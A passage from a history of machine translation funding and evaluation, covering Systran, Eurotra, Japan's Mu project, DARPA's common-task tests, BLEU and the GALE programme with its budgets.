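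The Grenoble group had a similar experience. Its Russian–French system never went into service, though there is no sign that quality was the obstacle. The group tested the system on some 600,000 words of scientific text, and Boitet, judging his own laboratory, considers its 1970 output much better than that of any Russian–English system at the time. The French Defence Ministry's research office had paid for the work, but it did not want translations itself and did not press the rest of the ministry to develop the system.

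Logos, an American company founded around the time of ALPAC's report, lost its users twice. It sold an English–Vietnamese system until American involvement in the Vietnam War ended in 1973, then worked on Farsi with military support until the fall of the Shah of Iran. After that it turned to commercial translation. A company that depends on one government customer can lose its market for reasons unrelated to its product.

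### Japan

Japan had the strongest revival of the 1980s. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University directed the government's Mu project on translation between Japanese and English. He had four years of secure funding, and at least 15 companies took part.

Boitet compares this with a French national project of the same years. The French funding agency put a single company in charge, which had no experience of language processing and was in financial difficulty. The project got about 25 person-years of funding, negotiated a year or less at a time and usually paid late. It lost its final year of funding when a new government abolished the agency in 1986. Boitet's group had supplied much of the technology, so he had reason to blame the management. But the difference in funding is clear, and the French project also produced good science and no commercial success.

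The Japanese companies also sold MT systems. Toshiba had one on small computers by about 1983, and Fujitsu, NEC, Sharp and others followed. Sales of the workstation systems fell short of expectations. They never paid back the cost of research and covered continuing support in only a few cases. Boitet suspects that the makers tried to serve both watchers and revisors with one design, which was too expensive for watchers and not good enough for revisors. Japanese MT lasted through the 1980s because the companies absorbed the losses and the government supported it.

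The government's own system had the opposite problem from the Commission's. Around 1990 a public information centre, JICST, began using a version of Mu to translate the titles and abstracts of scientific papers. Boitet thinks the raw output was good enough for people who wanted to know what a paper was about. But JICST had staff revise it to a professional standard, and the cost limited how much the centre could translate.

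### Eurotra

While the Commission's translators were refusing Systran, European researchers, many of whom disliked the purchase of an American system, were planning its replacement. In November 1982 the Council of Ministers, which represents the Community's governments, approved a programme called Eurotra. According to the programme's official record on CORDIS, *Research and development programme (EEC) for a machine translation system*, the Council wanted an "operational system prototype" that industry could then develop. The prototype would handle every official Community language, but only in one subject and a few kinds of text. *EUROTRA* (Arnold and Sadler, 1992), written by two participants at the University of Essex, describes a second aim, to spread expertise in language computing to every member state.

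The second aim made the first harder. About 17 university institutes shared the work, in language groups that had equal standing regardless of how much translation the Commission needed from each language. Eurotra had more than 200 researchers at its peak (Maegaard 1995, *EUROTRA, History and Results*). They had to cover 42 directions of translation among seven languages, and 72 after Spain and Portugal joined the Community.

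To avoid writing 72 complete systems, the researchers divided translation into three steps. An analysis program for each language would turn a sentence into an abstract structure that left out word order, verb endings and other surface details. A transfer program would replace the words with those of the other language and change as little else as possible. A synthesis program would turn the result into a sentence in that language. Nine languages then needed only nine analysis and nine synthesis programs, and the 72 transfer programs could be small. But this worked only if groups in twelve countries built their abstract structures in the same way, and early on they could barely discuss this. Arnold and Sadler recall that the problem of "different training and scientific background" came up so often that people referred to it by its initials.

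The money came from the Community and national governments. The Community's share rose from 16 million ECU (the accounting currency that preceded the euro) to 27.5 million, and then to 37.5 million with a two-year extension. *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy, Research and Technology* (Desama, 1990) sets out these increases for the European Parliament. National governments paid roughly as much again for most of the period. The total across the phases was about 63 million ECU. This was a lot for MT but little by the standards of European technology policy, since the Community put about 1,600 million into its main computing programme between 1987 and 1992.

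An official review panel under A. E. Pannenborg reported in 1987 that Eurotra was badly managed, its software performed poorly and its dictionary work was very uneven, though the panel praised the linguistic research. It told the programme to put good software and a usable prototype first. The Council responded in 1989 by granting another 7 million ECU. A year later Desama told Parliament that the prototype would not be ready and that only some single-language modules could interest industry. The dictionary had nearly 12,000 entries, against a target of about 20,000. He thought the proposed extension covered work that Eurotra should already have finished, but he recommended it because of the progress in linguistics. His committee agreed by 12 votes to 5.

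The Eurotra programme closed in 1992. Oakley (1995), in *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason; the EUROTRA Experience*, says that nobody ever built an operational prototype. Arnold and Sadler maintain that the researchers built several working ones. Both statements can be true, because the programs ran in demonstrations but were slow and had small dictionaries. Arnold and Sadler acknowledge that most of them could not compare with commercial systems.

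Oakley thinks the choice of participants settled Eurotra's outcome. National officials named the institutes they already funded, software companies and translators had little part in the work, and the academics saw the project as a chance to do research. Hardly anyone worked on measuring performance. Boitet adds that committees decided technical questions by majority vote. Arnold and Sadler defend the general design, but agree that nobody resolved the conflict between research and development. Researchers dropped interesting ideas to meet the schedule, and developers had to build on software that was still experimental.

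Eurotra also delayed work on Systran before the project began. In the late 1970s the Commission's advisers recommended against adding German to Systran because they expected Eurotra to provide it soon. By 1982, the year the Council approved Eurotra, this had begun to look unlikely, and the Commission started adding German to Systran. Pigott considers the delay a mistake.

### What Eurotra left behind

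The most useful result came from outside the programme. A Danish research centre used Eurotra's technology to build PaTrans, which translates chemical patents from English into Danish. A translation company began using it in May 1994 and was soon saving 60 to 75 percent of its translator costs, according to Maegaard, who worked at the centre.

The Danish team made this possible by speeding up the analysis and adding what it called a failsoft mechanism. Eurotra's own main system produced only well-formed sentences, so its output was normally correct, but it might produce nothing at all. When the grammar could not deal with a sentence, PaTrans put out whatever it had worked out and marked the result so that the person correcting it would take special care. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that a translation should show its reader where it might be wrong.

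Oakley regards the research community as Eurotra's main achievement. Some countries had no computational linguistics before Eurotra, and most of the institutes that had grown up around it survived its end. A second review panel, under André Danzin, had recommended a broader programme of language research, and the European Community set one up with about 22 million ECU. Eurotra never produced the promised system, but unlike in the American bust, funding for the researchers mostly continued under another name.

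### Did having several funders help?

Set side by side, the cases look like this:

| Project | Who paid | Who used it | Standard of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran, US Air Force | German Research Foundation, then the Air Force | Readers of Russian technical papers | Quick access to the content | Still in use in 1993 |
| Systran, Commission, to 1988 | The Commission | A few staff translators | A draft worth revising | About 2,000 pages in 1988 |
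| Systran, Commission, from 1989 | The Commission | People who needed the gist | A fast, readable version | 40,000 pages in the first year |
| METEO | Canadian government | The weather service | Very little correction | 80,000 words a day by 1995 |
| TAUM's aviation system | Canadian government | Nobody | Accurate manuals | Stopped in 1981 |
| Grenoble, Russian–French | French Defence Ministry | Nobody | Better quality than rivals | Never in service |
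| Mu and its successor | Japanese government, with companies taking part | Readers of scientific abstracts | Professional quality | In service from about 1990, at high cost |
| Eurotra | The Community and its member governments | Nobody | A prototype for industry, and wider expertise | Closed in 1992 without the prototype |

The clearest common factor among the systems that lasted is that their users accepted rough output. METEO is a partial exception because its output became very good, but the weather service first put up with years of heavy correction.

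Having several funders also helped Systran, because each could decide for itself. Toma went to Bonn when Washington stopped paying, and the Commission's interest did not depend on the Air Force's. Eurotra ended despite having twelve governments behind it, because they all paid into one plan with one timetable and one closing date. Their involvement also slowed the start. After the Council's approval, it took almost three years for enough countries to sign contracts for the main work to begin. None of the governments had an agency waiting for the translations, so no user had a reason to defend the system when it was late.

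Because each government had built up its own group, every member state had people to take part in the next programme. This suggests that spreading money across many countries protected researchers better than it protected their project.

### Waiting for another ALPAC

Some researchers who had lived through the 1960s expected another collapse in funding. At a conference in 1984, Margaret King of the University of Geneva chaired a discussion titled *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due?* (King, 1984). Her introductory paper described growing interest in Europe and Japan, and reported that some people saw strong parallels with the years just before 1966. Others thought that better linguistics, better computers and more realistic expectations among funders and researchers justified cautious optimism. King did not say which side she took, but she had a good deal at stake because she had led the group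 that coordinated Eurotra's planning.

The closest thing to a second ALPAC report was Pannenborg's review of Eurotra three years later. His panel criticized the software just as severely, but it asked for changes to the work, and the funding continued.

In 1989 the Japanese electronics industry's development association published a survey of MT in Japan as an answer to ALPAC, with a title that began "A Japanese View of Machine Translation". Japanese companies that exported machinery and electronics needed manuals their foreign customers could read, and ALPAC had not considered needs like this. In 1992, when American government funding for MT was already returning, a panel of American researchers published a study of the Japanese work.

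## How did American funding come back in the 1980s and 1990s?

American government money for MT research came back through speech recognition. John Pierce had attacked that field too. In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report and writing on his own this time, he published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Pierce thought the glamour blinded the researchers as much as their funders. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a speech researcher at IBM, quotes the letter's harshest passages.

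Part of Pierce's case was the technical argument that people guess much of what they hear from what they already know. *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a 2015 Japanese article by Sadaoki Furui that borrows Pierce's title, repeats Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bar-Hillel had made much the same argument about translation.

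Pierce also criticized the field's methods. He thought the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything others could build on. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". This was the more damaging complaint, because a funder might accept a limited machine, but not a field where more money would produce neither useful machines nor knowledge. According to Furui, the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories, where Pierce was an executive, until a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it some years later.

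### How long was the gap?

Liberman holds that Pierce's two interventions halted most American research on MT and speech recognition. In his talks he dates the funding gap to 1975–1986. Hutchins says the MT gap began in 1966 and lasted about twenty years, so the two roughly agree on when it ended. Their starting dates probably differ because Hutchins counts from the loss of most of the money, and Liberman from the end of the last projects, such as the one at Texas.

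Speech recognition also had a large sponsor after Pierce's letter. ARPA, the Defense Department agency now called DARPA, began a speech understanding project in 1971 and ran it for six years. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that its sponsors declared it a success because it "met its goals", which he thought were easy. He calculated that the artificial language the systems had to recognize gave them, in effect, about two words to choose from at each point, compared with about seven in IBM's own artificial language. Other researchers remember the project as a disappointment that put DARPA off speech recognition.

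In March 1994, Hovy wrote in *Session 4* that DARPA had begun its MT programme about two and a half years earlier, so the money that returned in 1986 was for speech. Although the Air Force went on paying for Systran, MT researchers waited about 25 years after ALPAC for a comparable programme of their own, longer than either Liberman's or Hutchins's dates suggest.

### Charles Wayne's answer

The method that revived funding came partly from IBM, which had kept working on speech without government help. IBM was interested in speech recognition because it seemed likely to need a lot of computing, and the company feared that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. Fred Jelinek joined the project in 1972. His group compared methods by running them on the same recordings and having a computer count the errors. Liberman calls this a "nearly glamour- and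 deceit-proof" way around Pierce's objection.

Charles Wayne, who started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA in 1986, applied the same rule to competing research groups. DARPA defined the task and gave every team the same recordings and transcripts to develop its system on. About twice a year, the teams ran their systems on new recordings, and a neutral agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the results. DARPA called this the common task method.

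Speech recognition suits this kind of test because there is usually only one right answer. The usual measure is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If someone says 50 words and the machine gets three wrong, leaves out one and adds one, the error rate is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent. A team could not pick its own test sentences, as the Georgetown group had in 1954. Because everyone used the same data, other researchers could also see whether a new method had lowered the error rate, and copy it if it had.

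Liberman thinks DARPA adopted the method mainly to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit, and in *Reproducible Science at AAAS 2011* (2011) he says it began as insurance against fraud. It later had other advantages. New groups could join easily because they got a well-defined problem and the data to work on it. Most importantly for funding, regular scores gave officials evidence of gradual progress, which they could use to defend their budgets for years before anyone had a product that many people wanted.

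Many researchers disliked the method at first. They complained that being told exactly what to do and then tested over and over made them feel they were back in kindergarten, and the tests did take away some of their freedom to choose their own problems. Engineers who agreed with Pierce objected more seriously that no amount of measuring will turn water into gasoline, and they were right that a test can only record progress if progress is possible. But the complaints faded as error rates fell, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

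### The Linguistic Data Consortium

A shared test needs shared data, which was expensive. Jelinek's group at IBM wanted to cut the cost of dictionaries and large collections of text by sharing them. In 1987 Jelinek went to DARPA to say that the United States needed a national collection, and Wayne's superior, Jack Schwartz, assigned Wayne to set up an organization. Jelinek thought IBM should not host it because the owners of useful texts would charge a rich company too much, so he asked colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania whether they would.

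The result was the Linguistic Data Consortium, founded at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 with a DARPA grant. It collects speech recordings, texts and dictionaries and distributes them to its members, including universities, companies and government laboratories. Without a shared source of data, small teams would have had little chance in the tests, since by 1993 even the largest companies could not easily afford all the data they needed. The consortium has outlasted the programmes it was set up to serve.

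### Three ways to translate

DARPA's MT programme paid for three systems, and the people who built them disagreed about almost everything.

| System | Builders | First language pair | Method | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | IBM | French to English | Statistics from translated texts | Fully automatic translation |
| Pangloss | Carnegie Mellon, New Mexico State and the University of Southern California | Spanish to English | Grammars and a store of concepts | Translation with a person answering the system's questions |
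| Lingstat | Dragon Systems | Japanese to English | A mixture | Helping an English speaker write a translation |

Pangloss began as an "interlingual" system, which tried to convert a Spanish sentence into symbols for its meaning that did not depend on any language, and then to produce English from those symbols. Eurotra's design had needed a transfer program for every pair of languages. Hovy, whose institute helped build Pangloss, points out that a neutral code for meaning removes that step. But Pangloss required a very large store of concepts, over 70,000 by 1994.

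Candide had no such store. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, describe a method borrowed from IBM's speech recognizers. The program pretends that the French sentence F started as an English sentence E and was garbled on the way. It then looks for the most likely original:

best E = the E that maximizes P(F | E) × P(E)

P(F | E), the translation model, is the probability that the English sentence would be translated as this French one. P(E), the language model, is the probability that someone would write the English sentence. In *Le chien a mangé mes devoirs*, for example, *devoirs* can mean "homework" or "duties", and the translation model might allow either. But "ate my homework" appears more often than "ate my duties" in the language model's training text, so the system chooses "The dog ate my homework".

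The program learned both sets of probabilities from text. It started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. Because "dog" and *chien* often appeared in matching sentences, it raised the probability of that pair. It then used the new probabilities to guess which words matched in each pair of sentences, and went through the text again. The training text was 2,205,733 pairs of English and French sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. The calculation took about 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days on fifteen workstations.

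Even this much English text lacked many of the three-word sequences that a new document would contain. Of the 75 million different sequences in the text, 54 million appeared only once. Candide therefore combined its counts of three-word sequences with counts of word pairs and single words. IBM also trained an extra model to choose translations by context, since "run" is translated differently in "run the program" and "run the race". The training took so much computer time that IBM did this only for the 2,000 most common English words.

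Weaver's similar suggestion of 1949 was still out of favour when the IBM group submitted its first results to a leading conference in 1988. An anonymous reviewer rejected the paper, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". Three years later DARPA was paying for the work. A common test let researchers with an unfashionable method be judged on their results by someone other than their rivals.

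### Testing translations

A sentence can have many correct translations, so DARPA couldn't just count errors as it did in speech recognition. It hired a contractor, PRC (formerly the Planning Research Corporation), to run tests that relied on human judgement. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

In 1992 PRC wanted to compare systems that translated from different languages. It had professionals translate English news articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, had the systems translate them back into English, and asked readers questions about the articles. But when a reader got a question wrong, no one could tell whether the machine translation or the human one was at fault. PRC also asked panels of professional translators to grade the output on a government scale meant for human translators. It was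 hard to assemble the panels for a week or more, and the panelists found it very difficult to agree. The machines also made so many odd errors that PRC had to alter the scale.

From 1993 PRC used ordinary readers of English and three tests:

- **Adequacy.** PRC divided a professional translation into fragments, usually of 5 to 20 words. The reader rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning was present in the machine's version.
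- **Fluency.** The reader rated each sentence from 1 to 5 as English, without seeing the professional translation.
- **Comprehension.** The reader answered multiple-choice questions about the article, using only the translation.

The adequacy test resembled the one Carroll had designed for ALPAC. The main difference was that PRC tested the systems repeatedly, comparing them with each other and with their own earlier output, so a bad system could still do well by improving.

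White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, rescored the 1992 translations with the new tests, which makes the first two years comparable. Systran took part as a benchmark:

| French to English | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

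Candide's translations were in better English than Systran's but lost more of the meaning. This is roughly what one would expect from a program that strongly favored ordinary-sounding English, and Bar-Hillel had warned about this failing in 1960. As both systems improved, Candide narrowed Systran's lead in preserving meaning, while Systran, a product of the 1960s, gained slightly more in fluency than Candide did.

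In January 1994 PRC invited many more commercial and institutional systems, and 13 took part. It also changed the scale so that the lowest possible rating counted as 0 instead of 0.2, which means that these scores can't be set beside the earlier ones:

| January 1994 | Comprehension | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *French:* Candide | 0.781 | 0.524 | 0.638 |
| *French:* XLT, the best system | 0.851 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
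| *Spanish:* Pangloss | 0.570 | 0.176 | 0.377 |
| *Spanish:* SPANAM, the best system | 0.798 | 0.520 | 0.719 |
| *Japanese:* Lingstat | 0.509 | 0.114 | 0.147 |
| *Japanese:* best score by another system | Below 0.509 | 0.211 | 0.223 |

Pangloss came last in Spanish on every test. In Japanese, Lingstat came first for comprehension but last for fluency and adequacy. This is hard to explain, but chance may have played a part, because the comprehension test had only 120 questions per system and Lingstat beat the lowest-scoring system, Systran, by about 15. White and colleagues found that the choice of readers, the texts, the subject matter and the order of the articles all affected the scores significantly. In August 1994 they used 100 articles from each language instead of 20.

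They also report that SPANAM, which the Pan American Health Organization had built for its own use, improved on all three tests between 1993 and 1994, but its published comprehension score fell from 0.854 to 0.798. Different articles and questions may explain the drop, but it shows how hard it was to measure a year's progress in translation with the precision speech researchers were used to.

### The test that DARPA dropped

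The early tests also measured whether the systems helped people translate. Novice translators at each research site did some articles by hand and others with the system's help. In 1992 people using Pangloss took 40 percent longer than by hand. In 1993 they took 31 percent less time, Candide users took 38 percent less, and Lingstat users took 60 percent less. The translations people made by correcting the machine's output were also slightly better than the ones they did by hand.

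ALPAC had asked for this sort of evidence, and it was more encouraging than ALPAC's own trial of postediting. DARPA stopped collecting it after January 1994. White and colleagues explain that "novice" covered too wide a range of skill, and that the results depended on the software's screen tools as well as the translation program. DARPA wanted to improve what it called the core technology, so it tested only fully automatic output. This made scientific sense because the remaining scores reflected fewer factors. But White and colleagues admit that people were unlikely to use any system then in development without substantial human help. After 1994, a team that made its system more useful to translators got no credit unless the raw output also improved.

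### What the scores did for statistical methods

The statistical system Candide lost to the best commercial French system on every measure in 1994, but it showed that a program could learn to translate from text, with much less hand-written knowledge, and come close to products with years of development behind them. That was enough for DARPA, which had said that it wanted to find out whether radical new approaches were viable. IBM's internal tests were also encouraging. DellaPietra and DellaPietra (1994), in *Candide*, report that the system translated 62 percent of short sentences from the Canadian Parliament accurately in 1993, up from 45 percent in 1992. The test was favourable, because these sentences came from the same source as most of the system's training text.

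The rival teams also borrowed from each other. Hovy noticed in 1994 that Pangloss had added statistical parts and a simple program that replaced words and phrases directly, while Candide had added a good deal of grammar. Regular tests probably encouraged this, because they made it easy to see what a rival did better.

The whole field changed quickly. Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the main conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Candide was only one cause. Speech recognition had already shown that statistical methods worked, and DARPA promoted them directly. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Fernando Pereira recalls a DARPA workshop on making language research more data-driven, where Jelinek led the argument and Pereira was not fully convinced.

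Robert Mercer and Peter Brown left IBM in 1993 for a hedge fund, Renaissance Technologies, and at least ten members of Jelinek's group eventually worked there. They had published their methods, and the Canadian text was available to anyone, so other researchers could continue their work.

### Did the tests bring the money back?

Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that only a programme built on Wayne's method could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

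Wayne's tests were probably not the only reason American funding came back. Some money had returned before he arrived, when DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983. This large AI research programme included speech recognition and was driven in large part by fear of Japan's plans for intelligent computers. Rivalry with Japan may have helped MT as well, since DARPA chose Japanese as one of its three languages and financial news as its first subject, which is an odd choice for a purely military programme. Europe and Japan also funded large MT projects in the 1980s without any common scored test.

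Cheaper computers and more digital text explain why the scores went up, not why the funding came back. By the late 1980s, the Canadian Parliament's proceedings were available in machine-readable form in both English and French. In its summary of a 2020 article by Liberman and Wayne, AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, credits more data and faster computers, along with clear targets, multiyear funding, and the tests.

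The best argument for the tests is that they kept the money coming. DARPA cut back much of its other AI research in the late 1980s, but it kept funding speech research and added MT in 1991. Regular scores gave officials a reason to continue that most AI projects couldn't offer. If the scores had stayed flat, the same tests would have given officials a reason to stop, much as Carroll's had for ALPAC. The method suited a field that was ready to make steady progress, and Wayne may have been lucky or perceptive in his timing. People who worked with him also say that he was unusually good at finding government offices that wanted the research, which the tests couldn't do for him.

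Nearly all of this history comes from people who took part in it. Liberman runs the consortium that DARPA founded, Jelinek's group received DARPA money, and White and colleagues ran the MT tests under contract. They knew the events well, but they had little reason to look for explanations in which the tests mattered less. None of them gives yearly budgets like the ones ALPAC published, so Liberman's statement that funding was stable for decades is hard to check. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reports that DARPA's funding for speech research declined in the late 1990s, when error rates had been falling for about ten years.

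## What did military programmes and their scores steer researchers towards after 2000?

After 2000, American defence money steered MT research mainly towards Arabic and Chinese, and almost always towards translation into English. By 2002 Charles Wayne, who had restarted DARPA's speech research in 1986, was running TIDES (Translingual Information Detection, Extraction, and Summarization). According to his talk in *Human Language Technology*, the programme aimed to let people who read only English find and understand important information in any language. He thought translation was the hardest of its four parts and probably the most important.

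### How sponsors chose the languages

Wayne gave two reasons for working on Arabic and Chinese. The languages were "clearly important", and they were very different from each other and from English, so a method that worked on both would probably work on other languages. DARPA sped up the Arabic work after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

He also said that military and intelligence agencies were very short of people who knew foreign languages, and that hiring more could not solve the problem. ALPAC had found the opposite for Russian in 1966. Wayne gave no figures for the shortage, but his argument depended more on the amount of foreign text and speech that had become available electronically, which was too much for any realistic number of translators.

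Other programmes chose languages based on where American troops were. The Phraselator, a device that played recorded translations of a few thousand English phrases, was already in use in Afghanistan. Its successors were to cover Dari, Pashto and Farsi as well as Arabic and Chinese. By 2007 DARPA had sent 75 two-way translation systems for Iraqi Arabic to the field.

DARPA's choice of languages also affected researchers it did not pay. NIST still ran the scored common tests, and DARPA paid to run them but did not cover the cost of taking part. Many groups entered without DARPA funding. In 2005 NIST used 100 news agency articles each in Arabic and Chinese, with four professional translations of every article. A small university team could not have afforded that, so the tests made Arabic and Chinese news convenient to study. A year later NIST (2006) added internet newsgroups, broadcast news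 and broadcast conversation, some of it from Al Jazeera and Dubai TV.

### How BLEU works

The month before his talk, Wayne's programme had held its first translation test with automatic scoring. IBM researchers had recently developed BLEU, the best-known automatic score. It compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations, called references, on the assumption that better translations share more words and phrases with them.

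The program first works out what fraction of the machine's words also appear in the reference. It does the same for sequences of two words, and usually for three and four. Then it takes the geometric mean of these fractions, and lowers the result if the machine's translation is too short:

BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the fraction of single words that match, p₂ the fraction of two-word sequences, and so on up to length n. If the machine's translation has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. Without the penalty, a system could get a perfect score by printing only the few words most likely to match. A word also counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help.

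Suppose the reference is "the committee cut the funding", and we use only one- and two-word sequences:

| | "the committee cut funding" | "the committee raised the funding" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Two-word sequences that match | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Geometric mean | √(1 × 0.667) = 0.816 | √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 |
| Penalty | e^(1 − 5/4) = 0.779 | 1 |
| **Score** | **0.636** | **0.632** |

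The first translation only drops an article and the second reverses the meaning, yet their scores are almost the same. "The committee reduced the funding", a correct translation, would also score 0.632, because the program treats "raised" and "reduced" alike when neither is in the reference.

This example makes BLEU look a little worse than it is in practice. BLEU usually counts matching sequences of up to four words, so both translations would score zero, because neither contains a four-word sequence from the reference. Researchers therefore add up the matches over a whole test set, where chance differences in wording partly cancel out. Using several references also helps, because "reduced" may appear in one of them.

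### The evidence for and against BLEU

BLEU's main advantage is that it costs almost nothing to use. DARPA's tests in the 1990s needed panels of readers, so a team might learn only once a year whether its translations had improved. With BLEU, it could find out the same day. Early studies found that BLEU scores agreed closely with human ratings of whole systems, but much less closely with ratings of single sentences.

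Researchers soon had their programs adjust themselves to raise the score. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) trace this to minimum error rate training, Franz Och's 2003 method for tuning a translation system directly on BLEU or a similar measure. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that the entry human judges ranked first in NIST's 2005 Arabic test came only sixth by BLEU. English speakers had edited that entry's machine output, which made it easier to understand without making its wording much closer to the reference translations.

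Joseph Olive, who managed DARPA's next translation programme, had similar doubts. In *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006), he called BLEU a great research tool for scores between 20 and 50 (out of 100), but objected that it was insensitive to accuracy and to whether a reader could understand the text. He showed his audience output from two systems in the 2005 test, one with a score of 0.51 and the other 0.34, and asked which was which. One sample was clumsy but understandable. The other had lost its main verb, so that the head of the nuclear inspectors "today, Monday, that" they needed a few more months in Iraq. Two sentences prove little about two systems, but it is hard to guess which system scored higher.

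Olive also complained that BLEU favoured statistical systems, because researchers often tuned them on BLEU itself and they therefore tended to choose the same words as the references. A system built from hand-written rules might choose different words that were just as good. This probably gave researchers another reason to abandon rules, besides the real improvement in statistical translation.

### GALE and its yearly targets

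Olive's programme was GALE, for Global Autonomous Language Exploitation. Its goal, according to DARPA's call for proposals, was "eliminating the need for linguists and analysts" (quoted in Military.com's *DARPA*, 2005). Software would transcribe and translate Arabic and Chinese broadcasts, websites and documents, then pick out what a commander needed to know.

Instead of BLEU, GALE measured how much correction a translation needed. A human editor compared it with a carefully checked human translation and changed it until it had the same meaning:

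Accuracy = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of words)

In Olive's example, a text about an assassination in Iraq, the machine translated the name Al-Qaeda, which means "the base", as an ordinary word and turned the city of Baquba into "the city of penalty". The editor needed 11 changes in 33 words, so the accuracy was 67 percent.

This measure does better on the committee example. "The committee cut funding" needs no change and gets 100 percent, while "the committee raised the funding" needs one change in five words and gets 80 percent. But 80 percent is high for a translation that reverses the meaning, and it would have passed GALE's first-year target for text. Olive also planned a weighted version and a test in which people answered questions after reading the translation.

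DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, the research company BBN and the non-profit institute SRI International. It chose them from 21 bids, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Firms Continue GALE Work on Automated Translation*. Each leader brought in university groups. BBN's partners included Cambridge, Edinburgh, MIT and a laboratory in France, so the American military's choice of languages also shaped research in Europe.

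| | Before GALE | First-year target | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from text | 55% | 75% | 90–95% |
| Translation from speech | 35% | 65% | 90–95% |

The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reports that DARPA threatened to drop the worst team each year, or to close the whole programme. The head of BBN's team called being dropped "unthinkable". In the first evaluation, the teams largely met their targets, which required them to nearly halve their errors in a year. DARPA kept all three teams and made the next year's test stricter.

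DARPA's third-year "go/no-go" targets covered news text, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. Makhoul (2010), in *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III*, writes that BBN's team met all four for Arabic but only the web target for Chinese. He adds that its results were the best of any team in both languages, which suggests that the others missed the Chinese targets too.

BBN stayed in the programme and made Chinese a priority for the next phase. *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* (Speech Technology) reports that BBN had received an extra $5 million that year to help meet its Chinese goals, on top of $13 million for Arabic. *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing* (Speech Technology) reports that it received another $17 million in the final year. DARPA also held a "retest" in January 2008. *Development of SRI's translation systems for broadcast news and broadcast conversations*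 (Zheng, Wang and Ayan, 2008) describes new Arabic and Chinese systems built for it. So a disappointing score did not necessarily end a team's funding. DARPA had gathered many of the best groups into three teams, and would have found it hard to replace them.

Chinese had proved harder than Arabic in the tests, and BBN's researchers found that human translators also scored lower on it. Dropping the best team for missing a target that was probably too high would have been a poor use of the test. But if the teams realized this, the threat of being dropped can't have worried them much.

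DARPA promised that GALE would reach almost perfect translation in about five years, a final goal that resembled the forecasts of 1954. Its eventual successes were narrower. Brandeis University's *DARPA grant exploring auto-translation of Chinese* repeats DARPA's claim that the software translated formal Arabic more accurately than human translators did on a first pass. DARPA did not make the same claim for Chinese or conversation. The yearly scores probably helped protect the programme's budget even when a team missed a target, as they had for speech research.

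The software did not replace linguists either, at least at the US military's Central Command. Olive reports that before May 2004 its media-monitoring office had two people and used only English sources. A year after the software arrived, the office had ten people, who went through 5,000 Arabic documents a week and sent about 300 for human translation. By March 2006 it had 19 people, including four linguists. The software made so much more Arabic worth looking at that the office needed more staff. The CIA's Paul Borel had predicted roughly this in 1960, when he argued that more translation would create more demand.

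### The money

These figures, in millions of dollars, come from DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2008) and the budget it published in February 2010. The second column includes GALE, the soldiers' translation devices and work on captured documents.

| Fiscal year | GALE | All DARPA language translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| 2008 (planned) | 48.9 | 71.4 |
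| 2009 | 46.4 | 75.2 |
| 2010 (estimated) | 37.4 | 66.8 |
| 2011 (requested) | 22.9 | 52.3 |

GALE's five years in the table add up to about $206 million. All the agencies together spent $19.8 million on MT up to 1965, or roughly $135 million in 2007 prices, but GALE's money also paid for speech recognition and summaries.

In 2010 DARPA expected the second column to fall to about $36 million by 2015, half of its peak. The decline was steep but spread over six years, and new programmes were starting as GALE ended. For the next programme, BOLT, SRI's contract alone was worth up to $41.5 million over five years (SRI International, *DARPA Awards BOLT Program $7.1 million Contract to SRI-led Team*, 2012).

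### Informal speech and rare languages

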